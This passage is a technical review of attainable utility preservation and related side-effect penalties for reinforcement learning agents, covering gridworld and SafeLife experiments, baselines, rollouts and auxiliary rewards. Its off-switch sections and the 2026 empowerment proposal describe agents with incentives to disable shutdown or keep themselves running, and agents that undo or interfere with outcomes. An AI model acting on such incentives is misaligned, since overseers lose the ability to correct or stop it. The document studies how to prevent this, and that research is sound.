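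In general, the match needs more conditions. Krakovna and colleagues state that attainable utility generalises relative reachability if each state has its own reward function, which gives 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and if the agent cannot reach the state again later in the same episode. The last condition matters because reachability depends only on the first arrival, while attainable utility adds up the reward from every visit. Suppose two states are each one step away. The agent can stay in the first forever, but must leave the second after one step and cannot return. With a discount factor of 0.9, both have a reachability of 0.9, but their attainable utilities are 9 and 0.9. To match the relative reachability formula exactly, the attainable-utility measure must also count only losses, weight all states equally and use the same baseline.

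Turner and colleagues imitated these conditions in their 2019 experiments by clipping the Q-values between 0 and 1. Clipping can remove more than the effect of repeat visits. It turns every 8.1, 9 and 10 in the crate's attainable utilities into 1, so the penalty would be 0 for "right" and 2/3 for "down". Undiscounted reachability, which measures whether the robot can get to a state, however long it takes, gives the same penalties.

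Relative reachability still depends heavily on how the designers describe the world. Suppose the paint in the pink floor example is permanent. There are now six states, because the crate can be in any of three places on a floor of either colour. Pressing the button puts the three grey-floor states out of reach for good, for a penalty of 2.8/6, or 0.47. The penalty for jamming the crate in the corner is now 3.61/6, or 0.60. The change of colour affects none of the three crate goals, yet its penalty is more than three-quarters of the penalty for jamming the crate. AUP with the three crate rewards still gives no penalty for the paint, because the designers chose goals that do not involve it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which would give designers some of the same freedom with relative reachability.

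Their experiments include a variant of the crate example, in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The short route pushes it down into a corner and the slightly longer route pushes it to the right. Agents with no penalty took the short route. Averaged over 20 training runs, penalties for lost reachability and for changes in attainable utility both led to near-optimal behaviour with every baseline tried. A cruder penalty, *unreachability*, measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, and it failed every time. It would have worked in the three-state crate world, where it gives 0.1 for "right" and 1 for "down". In the actual grid, the robot's own position is part of the state, and after pushing the box right and bringing it back, the robot ends up on the other side of it. Neither push is exactly reversible, so both incur the maximum unreachability penalty, even though the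 agent loses more by pushing the box into the corner.

In these small worlds, there is no reason to prefer attainable utility to relative reachability for crates, since relative reachability also passed the crate level in the 2019 experiments by Turner and colleagues. It failed two other levels, but they trace this to its baseline and its indifference to gains, and expect it to pass if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as AUP does. The two methods differ more clearly in how much computation they need. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues call it intractable beyond gridworlds. AUP needs one Q-function for each auxiliary reward.

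### The SafeLife comparison

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test. SafeLife is a game played on a grid whose cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three are alive. Destroying one cell can therefore start a chain of births and deaths that ruins a pattern some distance away. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells next to it. The grid also contains green patterns, which the task reward ignores.

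In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues used four SafeLife tasks. In append-still-easy, the agent earns reward by building grey cells on blue squares. Append-still is the same task with more green cells in the way. Append-spawn adds spawners, which produce yellow cells at random. In prune-still-easy, the agent removes red cells. They compared five conditions:

- PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, here trained on the task reward alone.
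- DQN is another standard algorithm, also trained on the task reward alone.
- AUP is PPO trained on the AUP reward, with a single auxiliary reward. That reward is the output of a neural network that compresses what the agent sees into one number.
- AUP-proj is the same, except that the auxiliary reward is a random weighted sum of a coarse version of the screen.
- Naive is PPO trained on the task reward minus, roughly, the number of cells that differ from the start of the level.

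Training lasted five million steps, or six million on append-still. Each agent practised on a set of eight levels and was scored on those same levels. Each task had four such sets, most of them repeated with five random seeds.

The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted. It is an earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. A perfect score is zero, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

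| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward against PPO's | Naive against AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher | less reward, side effects also low |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | similar | less reward, far fewer side effects |
| append-still | 63% | lower | less reward, fewer side effects |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

AUP had fewer side effects than plain PPO on all four tasks, but the state-change penalty had even fewer on two of them. On append-still, episodes took about 780 steps with either AUP or the state-change penalty, compared with 472 for PPO. Of the other two conditions, DQN eventually earned more reward than AUP on append-still-easy, and AUP-proj did no better than PPO on prune-still-easy. The paper contradicts itself about AUP-proj on append-spawn. It describes both AUP-proj and DQN as extremely poor,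 but then reports that AUP-proj matched AUP's reward and had 48% fewer side effects than PPO.

Naive's good scores are less surprising given that the side-effect score itself measures state change, restricted to green cells. In the three tasks without spawners, the green cells would have stayed the same if the agent had done nothing, so Naive was trained on something close to the score used to test it. Turner and colleagues also make this point. The score does not measure whether the agent could have rebuilt what it disturbed, which is the distinction AUP is supposed to draw.

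Naive's lower reward fits the crate example better. Turner and colleagues report that AUP incurred little penalty for moving crates, since it could put them back later, while Naive was more constrained. But the comparison tested each penalty at only one strength, and a stronger penalty would also reduce both reward and side effects. Without results for Naive at several strengths, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from what each penalty measures.

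The append-spawn result has a different problem, because Naive and AUP differ in their baselines as well as in what they measure. Naive compares the present state with the initial state, while AUP compares an action with doing nothing at the same step. Spawners keep producing yellow cells whatever the agent does, and Naive penalises the agent for all of them. Wainwright and Eckersley had already seen this with their own version of the penalty: large negative rewards soon after the start outweighed the task reward, and the agent did better by destroying spawners than by letting them run. Changing the baseline can cause similar trouble even without a state-change penalty. In the 2019 gridworlds, an AUP agent that used the starting state as its baseline interfered with a moving pallet it should have left alone.

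A cleaner experiment would compare AUP with a penalty that counts the cells that differ between acting and not acting at each step. SafeLife's navigation levels would also suit the question well. In them, the agent has to cross either fragile green patterns, which do not recover, or chaotic yellow ones, which soon regrow. The immediate damage looks much the same in both cases. The 2020 comparison did not include these levels.

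### Whose abilities the penalty protects

The most serious objection to AUP is that its penalty doesn't include the robot's effect on what other people can achieve. Suppose a worker in the warehouse needs the crate on its mark but is too weak to pull it back from R. Adding the worker doesn't change the robot's Q-values, so "right" still has a penalty of 2.61. But the worker's attainable utility for R₁ drops from 10 to 0, so a crate on the open floor is as bad for them as one in the corner.

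In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) object that AUP and related methods consider only the agent's own future abilities. In their example, two agents both need the only key to a factory. In the version where both act at the same time, a first agent that cares only about itself leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second cannot finish its task and scores −123. If the first agent gives the other's reward a weight of just over 0.01, it returns the key on its way out, and the scores become −25 and −33. They did not run AUP on this problem, but AUP could miss the harm, because an agent that carries the key around can still enter the factory whenever it likes, so keeping the key need not lower any of its auxiliary Q-values.

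Their remedy is to add other agents' expected future rewards to the acting agent's own. Unlike AUP, this requires a probability distribution over what the others value and how well they will do, and a way to compare rewards between individuals who may use very different scales. Their proposal leaves open how to get the distribution.

Turner anticipated the objection when proposing the method in 2018, and replied that the agent's ability to achieve goals can stand in for ours. Measuring human abilities directly would be complicated, and Turner argued that using the agent's own gives better behaviour anyway. The argument has some merit, because if a robot and a worker share a building, neither can use a machine that has been smashed. In one of the 2019 gridworlds, AUP agents avoided bumping into a pacing human, although no reward function had been written to protect the human.

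The repeated game between designers and agent strengthens the reply, because the designers can still have the robot bring the crate back from R for the worker. But the worker has to wait, and if the robot breaks down or leaves the building, the crate stays at R. The stand-in is good as long as the agent is available and the designers keep correcting it, but it is poor for people who have to manage without the agent.

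Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, also objects that AUP protects the agent's own future options. Balogh's alternative judges an action by the least harm to other people that the agent can still guarantee afterwards, and blocks actions that do not meet a threshold. In one example, a thirsty person has two steps left and the only water is poisoned. Doing another job first hurts nobody immediately, but the method blocks it because it leaves the agent too little time to replace the water and serve it. Like AUP, this method considers what remains possible, but for the recipient rather than the agent. It requires people to specify what counts as harm, and its guarantees hold only if the agent's model of consequences is correct.

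*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an AI system that increases a combined measure of human power. The paper predicts that such a system would ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes, but would also protect its own existence and functionality. A system that people rely on for their power has a reason to keep itself running. This gives some support to Turner's claim about better behaviour, since AUP with the right baseline penalises an agent for avoiding shutdown. The comparison is loose, though, because the 2026 proposal is designed to increase human power, while AUP is designed only to leave abilities unchanged.

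A third approach keeps AUP's comparison with a reference action and changes what it compares. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train on

outcome − β · (harm rate)

where the harm rate is the probability that an individual does worse under the chosen action than under the reference action. They illustrate it with four patients who can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery for everyone both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time gives 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter.

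AUP averages over outcomes before comparing actions, whereas the harm rate compares the two actions for each individual first, so a gain for one patient cannot cancel out a loss for another. But nobody receives both treatments, so the data never show how an individual's two outcomes are correlated. Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation, and the harm rate depends heavily on it. If the chosen action is better by 1 on average and both outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a harm rate of 24% for a correlation of 0 and about 1.3% for a correlation of 0.9. They recommend trying a range of values. Their harm rate also covers only the outcome at the present step, so an action that hurts nobody today but removes a patient's later options has a harm rate of zero when the agent takes it.

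## The no-op as the point of comparison

The penalty for pushing the crate into the corner is 18 because the crate would otherwise have stayed on its mark. If the crate had already been sliding into the corner, the same push would have made no difference, and its penalty would have been zero. The penalty therefore depends on both the action and the *baseline*, the situation the formula compares the action's result with. AUP's baseline is the result of a single no-op in the current state. It avoids the bad incentives that two simpler baselines give agents, but it has other problems.

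### Three baselines

The baselines are easiest to compare with the next-state form of the penalty given earlier. When outcomes are certain, an action that leads to s′ has the penalty

γ · Σ |V_i(s′) − V_i(b)|, summing over i

where b is the baseline state. Let s₀ be the state in which the agent starts, and s_t its state after t steps. For an action taken in s_t, there are three main candidates for b:

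- Starting state: b is s₀.
- Inaction since the start: b is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had never done anything, which is the state after t + 1 no-ops from s₀.
- Stepwise inaction: b is the state that follows one no-op from s_t, whatever the agent did to get there.

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something about how the world comes to suit the correct reward. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world is already well arranged when the agent arrives. The baseline of inaction since the start assumes that processes already under way will arrange it well. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that such processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does, as people do when they work around a robot.

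"Inaction since the start" can also mean two things. Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world with one in which nobody had ever turned the AI on, while later work usually imagines the agent present but taking only no-ops. The two can differ, for example when a robot standing idle in a doorway blocks it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) make this distinction in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, noting that an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings.

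The older meaning is still used to judge outcomes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define baseline value as the value attained if nobody deploys the agent, and call any performance below it detrimental. They give the world without an agent its own transition probabilities, so they don't need a no-op. But their baseline is for assessing an agent, whereas a baseline inside a reward also has to give the agent good incentives while it acts.

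### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish towards a human, who eats it when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

Suppose one auxiliary reward pays 1 for each step on which the dish is uneaten, with γ = 0.9. At the start, its attainable utility is 10, because the agent could take the dish off the belt and keep it. Once the human has eaten the dish, the attainable utility is 0. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent then receives a penalty of 9 at every step for something the human did, and it can avoid this penalty by taking the dish before the human eats it. In the experiments, agents with this baseline did take the dish, whether the penalty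 measured relative reachability or attainable utility. Agents with either inaction baseline did not, because the human also eats the dish when the agent does nothing.

This failure is called *interference*, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for it. The test sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the side-effect term. An incentive to interfere exists if some policy then does better from the starting state than the default policy, such as doing nothing. AUP with stepwise inaction passes because the no-op's penalty is zero and no action can have a lower one.

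Inaction since the start passes the same test when outcomes are certain, but it fails on a second grid world from the 2018 paper. In this world the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking the vase off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had already warned that an inaction baseline causes trouble when the default outcome is undesirable. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent's best plan is therefore to take the vase off, collect the 50 and put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing an earlier effect to get back to the baseline is called *offsetting*.

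The crate shows where the incentive comes from. Nothing moves in the robot's world except by its own actions, so the starting state and inaction since the start are the same baseline. Suppose the robot has just pushed the crate from M to R. The discounted totals of the penalties are:

| What the robot does next | Starting state, or inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the crate in R for ever | 2.61 at every step, 26.1 in all | 2.61 |
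| pulls it back to M at once | 2.61 | 2.61 + 0.9 × 2.61 = 4.96 |

A baseline fixed at the start penalizes the robot at every step for each change it has made, until it reverses that change. If the task was to move the crate to R, this repeated penalty gives the robot a reason to undo its work as soon as it has the reward. With stepwise inaction, the robot is penalized only once for the change, and reversing it incurs a second penalty.

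In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent left the vase safe under every penalty that used the stepwise baseline. When the baseline was inaction since the start, every penalty that counted both gains and losses led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. A few other penalties did not. For example, undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses gives no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because the agent can always put it back, so the agent has no penalty to offset.

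*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) later adopted the stepwise baseline for much the same reasons. This baseline penalises each action only once and never penalises inaction, although the paper's penalty counts only negative effects.

### An off-switch two steps away

Because the stepwise baseline starts afresh at each step, it can miss effects that take time to appear. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an off-switch. The robot will shut down unless it selects the action "disable" at step 1 or step 2. The only auxiliary reward, R_on, pays 1 for every step on which the robot is running. If the robot disables the switch at step 1, it runs for ever:

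Q_on(s₁, disable) = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

For the no-op at step 1, the paper gives γ/(1 − γ), which would make the penalty exactly 1. But the stated rules lead to a different value. A robot that waits at step 1 is still running, so it earns 1 for that step. At step 2 it can disable the switch and run for ever. Therefore

Q_on(s₁, ∅) = 1 + γ · 1/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ)

The two Q-values are equal, so the penalty is zero. The printed value appears to omit the first step's reward, and Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reprints it unchanged. Correcting it slightly strengthens the paper's point. The full difference between running forever and being off is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. A one-step comparison captures at most 1 of that 250, and under the stated rules it captures none.

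The comparison works at step 2, when shutdown is imminent, and disabling the switch then has a penalty of 249. But the robot can avoid this penalty entirely by disabling the switch one step earlier.

Some delayed effects are still penalized. Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so they conclude that a stepwise baseline misses the damage by default. That is right for a penalty on the state of the world, since a falling vase is still whole. But attainable utility includes future rewards. If the vase has three steps left in the air and the agent cannot catch it, an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step with an intact vase is now worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of 10, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

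The one-step comparison gives a misleading baseline when the agent could still intervene later. In the off-switch example, the no-op's Q-value is calculated for a robot that waits one step and then disables the switch, which isn't doing nothing in the usual sense.

### Inaction rollouts

The repair is to make the agent do nothing for longer. An *inaction rollout* is a simulated run of no-ops. Write I(s) for the state that follows s after one no-op, and Iᵏ(s) for the state after k of them. To judge an action that leads from s to s′, the agent simulates k more no-ops from s′ and k more from I(s), and compares the attainable utilities at the two ends:

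Σ |V_i(Iᵏ(s′)) − V_i(Iᵏ(I(s)))|, summing over i

This leaves out the constant factor γ, which λ can absorb. With k = 0, it is the ordinary one-step comparison. With k = 1, a robot that disabled the switch at step 1 is still running at the end of its rollout, with a value of 1/(1 − γ), while a robot that waited is off, with a value of 0. The penalty now includes the full difference between these values. The crate's penalties don't change, because a crate that nobody touches stays where it is however long the rollout lasts.

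This is the single-horizon form, which Turner and colleagues use. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose k. If shutdown comes 20 no-ops after the states being compared and the rollout stops after 10, the penalty is zero again.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper avoids a fixed horizon by averaging over the whole rollout, with less weight on later states. For a source of value V_i, they define the *rollout value* as

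RV_i(s) = (1 − γ) · [V_i(s) + γ·V_i(I(s)) + γ²·V_i(I²(s)) + …]

and the penalty compares RV_i(s′) with RV_i(I(s)). The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so this is a true average. An agent doesn't have to add up an infinite series, because everything after the first term is the same series started one no-op later and multiplied by γ:

RV_i(s) = (1 − γ) · V_i(s) + γ · RV_i(I(s))

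The recursion printed in the paper puts the factor (1 − γ) on both terms, which does not follow from the definition. In a world where nothing moves by itself, I(s) = s, so the average of V_i over the rollout must be V_i(s). The recursion above gives this value, but at γ = 0.9 the printed version gives only 0.11 times V_i(s). The printed version also nearly eliminates the delayed effects the rollout is meant to capture. An effect three steps later should have 0.9³, or 73%, of the weight of an immediate one, but in the printed version it has 0.09³, less than a thousandth.

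For the off-switch at step 1, the rollout value after "disable" is 1/(1 − γ). After the no-op, the first state in the rollout has value 1/(1 − γ), because the robot could still save itself, and all later states have value 0, so the average is 1. The penalty is 1/(1 − γ) − 1, which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 249 at γ = 0.996. If shutdown is m no-ops away, the penalty is γᵐ/(1 − γ). For m = 20 this is 1.2 at γ = 0.9 and 231 at γ = 0.996. The penalty shrinks as the effect gets more distant, but there is no cut-off after which it becomes zero.

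Either form needs a model that predicts what happens when the agent does nothing. In the 2020 SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues returned to the one-step comparison and relied on a trained network's Q-values to capture later effects. They also note that some environments lack a no-op.

### The gridworld ablation

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a method at a time to find out what each part does. Turner and colleagues ran one in 2019 on five small levels, each with one possible side effect:

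- Options: pushing the crate into the corner.
- Damage: bumping into a human who paces back and forth.
- Correction: disabling the off-switch.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a human.

An episode ended when the agent reached its goal or was shut down, and otherwise after 20 steps. The agents saw only the primary reward, which was 1 for completing the task. A hidden score subtracted 2 from this reward if the side effect occurred, so an agent scored 1 for completing the task without the side effect, −1 for completing it with the side effect, and 0 for doing nothing. In Correction, the agent could reach the goal only if it disabled the switch, so the best possible score was 0, for accepting shutdown.

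Of the seven agents, Standard was an ordinary Q-learner with no penalty, and Model-free AUP learned from experience using the one-step comparison. The other five planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level, and rolled out no-ops through step 9 to calculate their penalties. AUP used stepwise inaction as its baseline and counted absolute changes. Starting state AUP and Inaction AUP differed from AUP only in their baseline, and Decrease AUP counted only losses. The relative reachability agent used inaction since the start as its baseline and also counted only losses.

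| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Standard | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting state AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction AUP | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
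| Decrease AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Every agent with a penalty passed Options and Damage, so those two levels show the value of having a penalty but don't show which baseline is better. Standard, which has no penalty, passed Offset and Interference because it had no reason to smash a rescued vase or stop a pallet. Failures on these two levels come from a penalty with the wrong baseline, and each wrong baseline produced the failure predicted for it.

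The agents' results differ most in Correction. Model-free AUP failed there because it lacked rollouts, and Decrease AUP failed because it ignored gains. Turner and colleagues also attribute Starting state AUP's failure to delayed effects, but there is a more direct explanation. The robot is running in the starting state, so under that baseline being switched off is the large deviation, and disabling the switch prevents it.

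That entry is also the least certain in the table. When Krakovna and colleagues ran the same level with their own code, every agent whose penalty used a starting-state baseline left the switch alone. They suggest this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. They have no stepwise results for this level because they assumed a deterministic world in their recursive rollouts, and the level is not deterministic.

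The results did not depend on the exact length of the rollouts, provided they were long enough for the relevant event to happen. But the planners had perfect models, the levels had only dozens of states, and the researchers chose each level to expose a known bad incentive. The table is therefore good evidence that the baselines create the predicted incentives, but little evidence of how often such incentives would matter elsewhere.

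### Tidying up

Offsetting is sometimes desirable. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. The agent should therefore close the door behind it, which undoes its earlier action.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. Suppose an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for an intact vase is worth 10, and the rollouts are long enough for the wind to break the vase. Opening the door leads to a broken vase in the rollout, so the agent receives a penalty of 10 whatever it does next. Once it is outside, the vase breaks by default, so walking off adds no further penalty. Closing the door adds another 10, because it saves a vase that would have broken during the no-ops and AUP penalises gains. The total penalty is therefore 20 if the agent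 closes the door and 10 if it leaves the door open.

Flo, summarising this line of work for the Alignment Newsletter, describes a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset. Krakovna and colleagues choose inaction since the start as the baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. To stop it from also smashing vases it has rescued, they would give the task reward in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. They argue that designers can reasonably be expected to do this, because it requires them to specify what the agent should do, not everything it should avoid.

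Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of the finished task. Some tasks also have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the consequences of the steps taken to complete it, which the agent should clean up. So far, this approach covers only tasks with a definite goal state.

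Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, think a short-term incentive to offset changes may be desirable, but warn that reversing old changes can cause severe harm because people may have made decisions that rely on them. They consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole policy for a limited window and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that window. The agent would then clean up within the window but still miss effects that appear afterwards.

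### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the inaction baselines depend on doing nothing being a sensible point of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment would cause a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues point out that a baseline of inaction since the start has the same problem if the agent takes over the wheel from a human when the car is already moving.

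The crate can be put in the same position. Suppose M is on a slope, so that the crate slides into the corner unless the robot uses a new action, "hold". From R, on level ground, everything works as before. The attainable utilities are still those in the original table, because a robot that wants the crate in M can hold it there. But the penalties at M are now very different:

| Action at M | Crate ends in | PENALTY against the no-op | PENALTY against "hold" |
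|---|---|---|---|
| no-op | C | 0 | 18 |
| down | C | 0 | 18 |
| hold | M | 18 | 0 |
| right | R | 18.81 | 2.61 |

Measured against the no-op, shoving the crate into the corner incurs no penalty, while keeping it out incurs a large one. Rollouts don't fix this, because if the robot holds the crate for one step and then does nothing, the crate slides into the corner anyway. The penalty for holding the crate falls to zero, and the penalty for shoving it stays at zero. Only moving the crate to safe ground is still penalized. Lindner and colleagues raise a similar objection using an agent that jumps, which can never prepare to land in a rollout of no-ops. They propose rolling out the agent's own policy after the action instead, which requires a model of what all its actions do, not just the no-op.

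The usual answer to the main problem is to choose a better default. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested using a conservative but reliable baseline policy. Overman and Bayati use this idea in their 2026 method derived from AUP, where a function picks a baseline action a₀(s) for each state. With Q-values, a₀(s) would replace ∅ in PENALTY.

The last column of the table shows the penalties when a₀(M) is "hold". The recoverable push again has a penalty of 2.61, and losing the crate has a penalty of 18 whether the robot shoves it or lets it go. For the car, the default could be to follow the road.

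Krakovna and colleagues (2020) disagree with part of this. They use the baseline to represent what happens by default, and it need not be safe, because its purpose is to filter out events the agent did not cause. This works for the sushi, which the human will eat with or without the agent, but less well for a driver, because a driver who stops steering causes the resulting crash.

Somebody has to supply a better default. Following the road is a good default only for driving, and Krakovna and colleagues expect such defaults to be hard to define without reference to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues add that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge takes time and is not always feasible, and they regard the problem as open for any task that needs continuous control. One of Overman and Bayati's options is the action that does the least harm by some known measure. But AUP was meant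 for designers who could not write down what counts as harm. On the slope, they would have to know that letting go of the crate is dangerous before the penalty could discourage it.

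## Choosing the auxiliary set

In the slope example, the penalty did not count the loss of the crate because it compared actions with the wrong default. A poor choice of auxiliary rewards can cause the same failure even when the default is sensible.

The formula places few requirements on the auxiliary set. The set must be finite, which rules out the 2018 version's set of all computable utility functions, and the agent needs a Q-function for each member, which it has to learn in practice. The rewards don't have to describe anything people want. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues do not assume that the set contains the correct reward, and one of their key findings is that AUP tends to preserve the agent's ability to optimize that reward anyway.

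Rewards that depend only on the state are the safer choice. In a discussion of the SafeLife results, Turner considers an agent with γ = 0, which values only its immediate reward. State-based rewards then produce no penalty, while random rewards for state-action pairs produce a penalty that is pure noise, unrelated to the action's effect on the world.

The auxiliary set also weights its rewards implicitly. A reward that appears twice counts twice, and one multiplied by ten counts ten times as much. SCALE divides the whole penalty by one number, so it doesn't change these relative weights.

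### What each reward detects

With the crate on its mark, the penalties for the two pushes depend heavily on which rewards the designers supply:

| Auxiliary set | right | down |
|---|---|---|
| only R₁ (pays for the crate on its mark) | 0.9 | 9 |
| only R₂ (pays for the crate on the open floor) | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| only R₃ (pays for the crate in the corner) | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| only a reward for the crate being anywhere off its mark | 0.9 | 0.9 |
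| only a constant reward | 0 | 0 |

With R₁, the penalty for the irrecoverable push is ten times that for the recoverable one. R₃ gives them nearly equal penalties, because "right" takes the crate one step further from the corner, "down" puts it there one step sooner, and a single step matters little. The reward for an empty mark gives both pushes the same penalty, because the mark is empty whether the crate is on the open floor or in the corner. A constant reward is the same whatever the robot does, so every penalty is zero for any value of λ.

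An auxiliary reward therefore registers the loss of the crate only if an agent pursuing that reward would do better with the crate somewhere else.

### A reward for every state

R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the full set of *state indicators* for the crate world. Each state has one reward, which is 1 in that state and 0 in all others. Relative reachability uses the same set.

Indicators offer something the other sets don't, which is a guarantee. Suppose that outcomes are certain and that the agent can stay in any state as long as it likes. Let action a lead to s′ and the no-op lead to b. Then for every reward R between 0 and 1, including the unknown correct one,

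γ · |V_R(s′) − V_R(b)| ≤ PENALTY(s,a)

The proof starts from the bound for reversible actions. If the quickest route from b to s′ takes k steps, V_R(s′) exceeds V_R(b) by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). The indicator for s′ has value 1/(1 − γ) in s′ and γ^k/(1 − γ) in b, so its value differs by exactly this amount. (If no route exists, γ^k becomes 0.) The difference for the indicator for b likewise bounds how far V_R(b) can exceed V_R(s′). The penalty includes both differences, so it is at least as large as the change in V_R.

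For "down", the penalty is 18, and no reward function with values between 0 and 1 can lose more than 9. The designers can get this protection without a theory of how goals are related, but they need one Q-function per state, and a SafeLife task has billions of states. The indicators also treat every difference in the description of the world as equally important. Relative reachability has the same problem, as the pink floor example showed.

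### Random rewards

In the 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues generated each auxiliary reward function by drawing a reward for every state uniformly between 0 and 1. By default, they used 30 of these functions and drew a new set for each trial. The random rewards carry no information about crates or humans, so any protection has to come from the structure of the environment.

In the crate world with γ = 0.9, a random reward contributes 0.33 to the penalty for "right" and 2.26 to the penalty for "down", averaged over all possible draws. The ratio is 6.8, close to the 6.9 for the three indicators. A single draw can mislead because one in three gives the corner the highest reward of the three positions, and the penalty for "down" is then at most 0.9. The chance that five independent draws all give the corner the highest reward is 1 in 243.

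When Turner and colleagues varied the size of the auxiliary set, about five random rewards were also enough for good behaviour in the real crate level. Larger sets reduced side effects further without hurting performance on the task.

This may not carry over to larger worlds. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n states has an average reward of n/(n + 1). Ignoring travel time, an agent that loses half of its ten reachable states sees the best available reward fall on average from 0.91 to 0.83. With a thousand states, the same proportional loss lowers it only from 0.999 to 0.998. When there are enough states, some remaining state is nearly always almost as good as the best one lost, so even a large loss of options barely changes how much of a random reward the agent can attain.

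Such rewards also become very hard to learn, because each state's reward is unrelated to its neighbours' and a neural network has no pattern to generalise from. In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues give this difficulty as their reason for using a different kind of reward in SafeLife.

### Random functions of a learned encoding

For SafeLife, the agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and an *autoencoder* was trained on what it saw. The autoencoder's encoder network compresses an observation into one or more numbers, and its decoder network is trained to rebuild the observation from them. If the encoder produces a single number, that number is the auxiliary reward. If it produces several, the auxiliary reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights drawn at random between 0 and 1.

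One such reward was enough to produce the reductions in side effects described earlier. Turner and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the settings by varying them on append-still-easy, using three randomly generated sets of levels and five random seeds for each.

Turner and colleagues tried encodings of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers, training on 8, 16 or 32 levels or on a new level in every episode. For every number of levels, even the worst AUP setting had fewer side effects than plain PPO. Longer encodings mostly led to more side effects. The learning curves suggest this is because their rewards were harder to learn, which probably made the agent's Q-values poor. With the single-number encoding, the agent earned less task reward as the number of levels grew. Turner and colleagues suspect that one number cannot describe so many levels. With a new level in every episode, a 16-number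 encoding looked promising on both side effects and task reward.

Turner and colleagues also tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary rewards. Using one worked well, but they described the results for more than two as poor, the reverse of the gridworld result. This surprised them, and they had no explanation.

The comparison may not have tested a varied auxiliary set, because it increased the number of rewards but kept the default encoding, which is a single number. As the paper describes the method, four auxiliary rewards built from a one-number encoding are identical or differ only by a constant factor. The agent would have learned four Q-networks without gaining a new goal. This does not explain why four rewards did worse than one, but it makes the result weak evidence against a varied set. A better test would increase the number of rewards and use an encoding long enough for them to differ.

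The levels also made a large difference. In this sweep, the default settings kept 98% of PPO's reward and left just over half of its side effects. In the main comparison on the same task, they left 27.8% of PPO's side effects.

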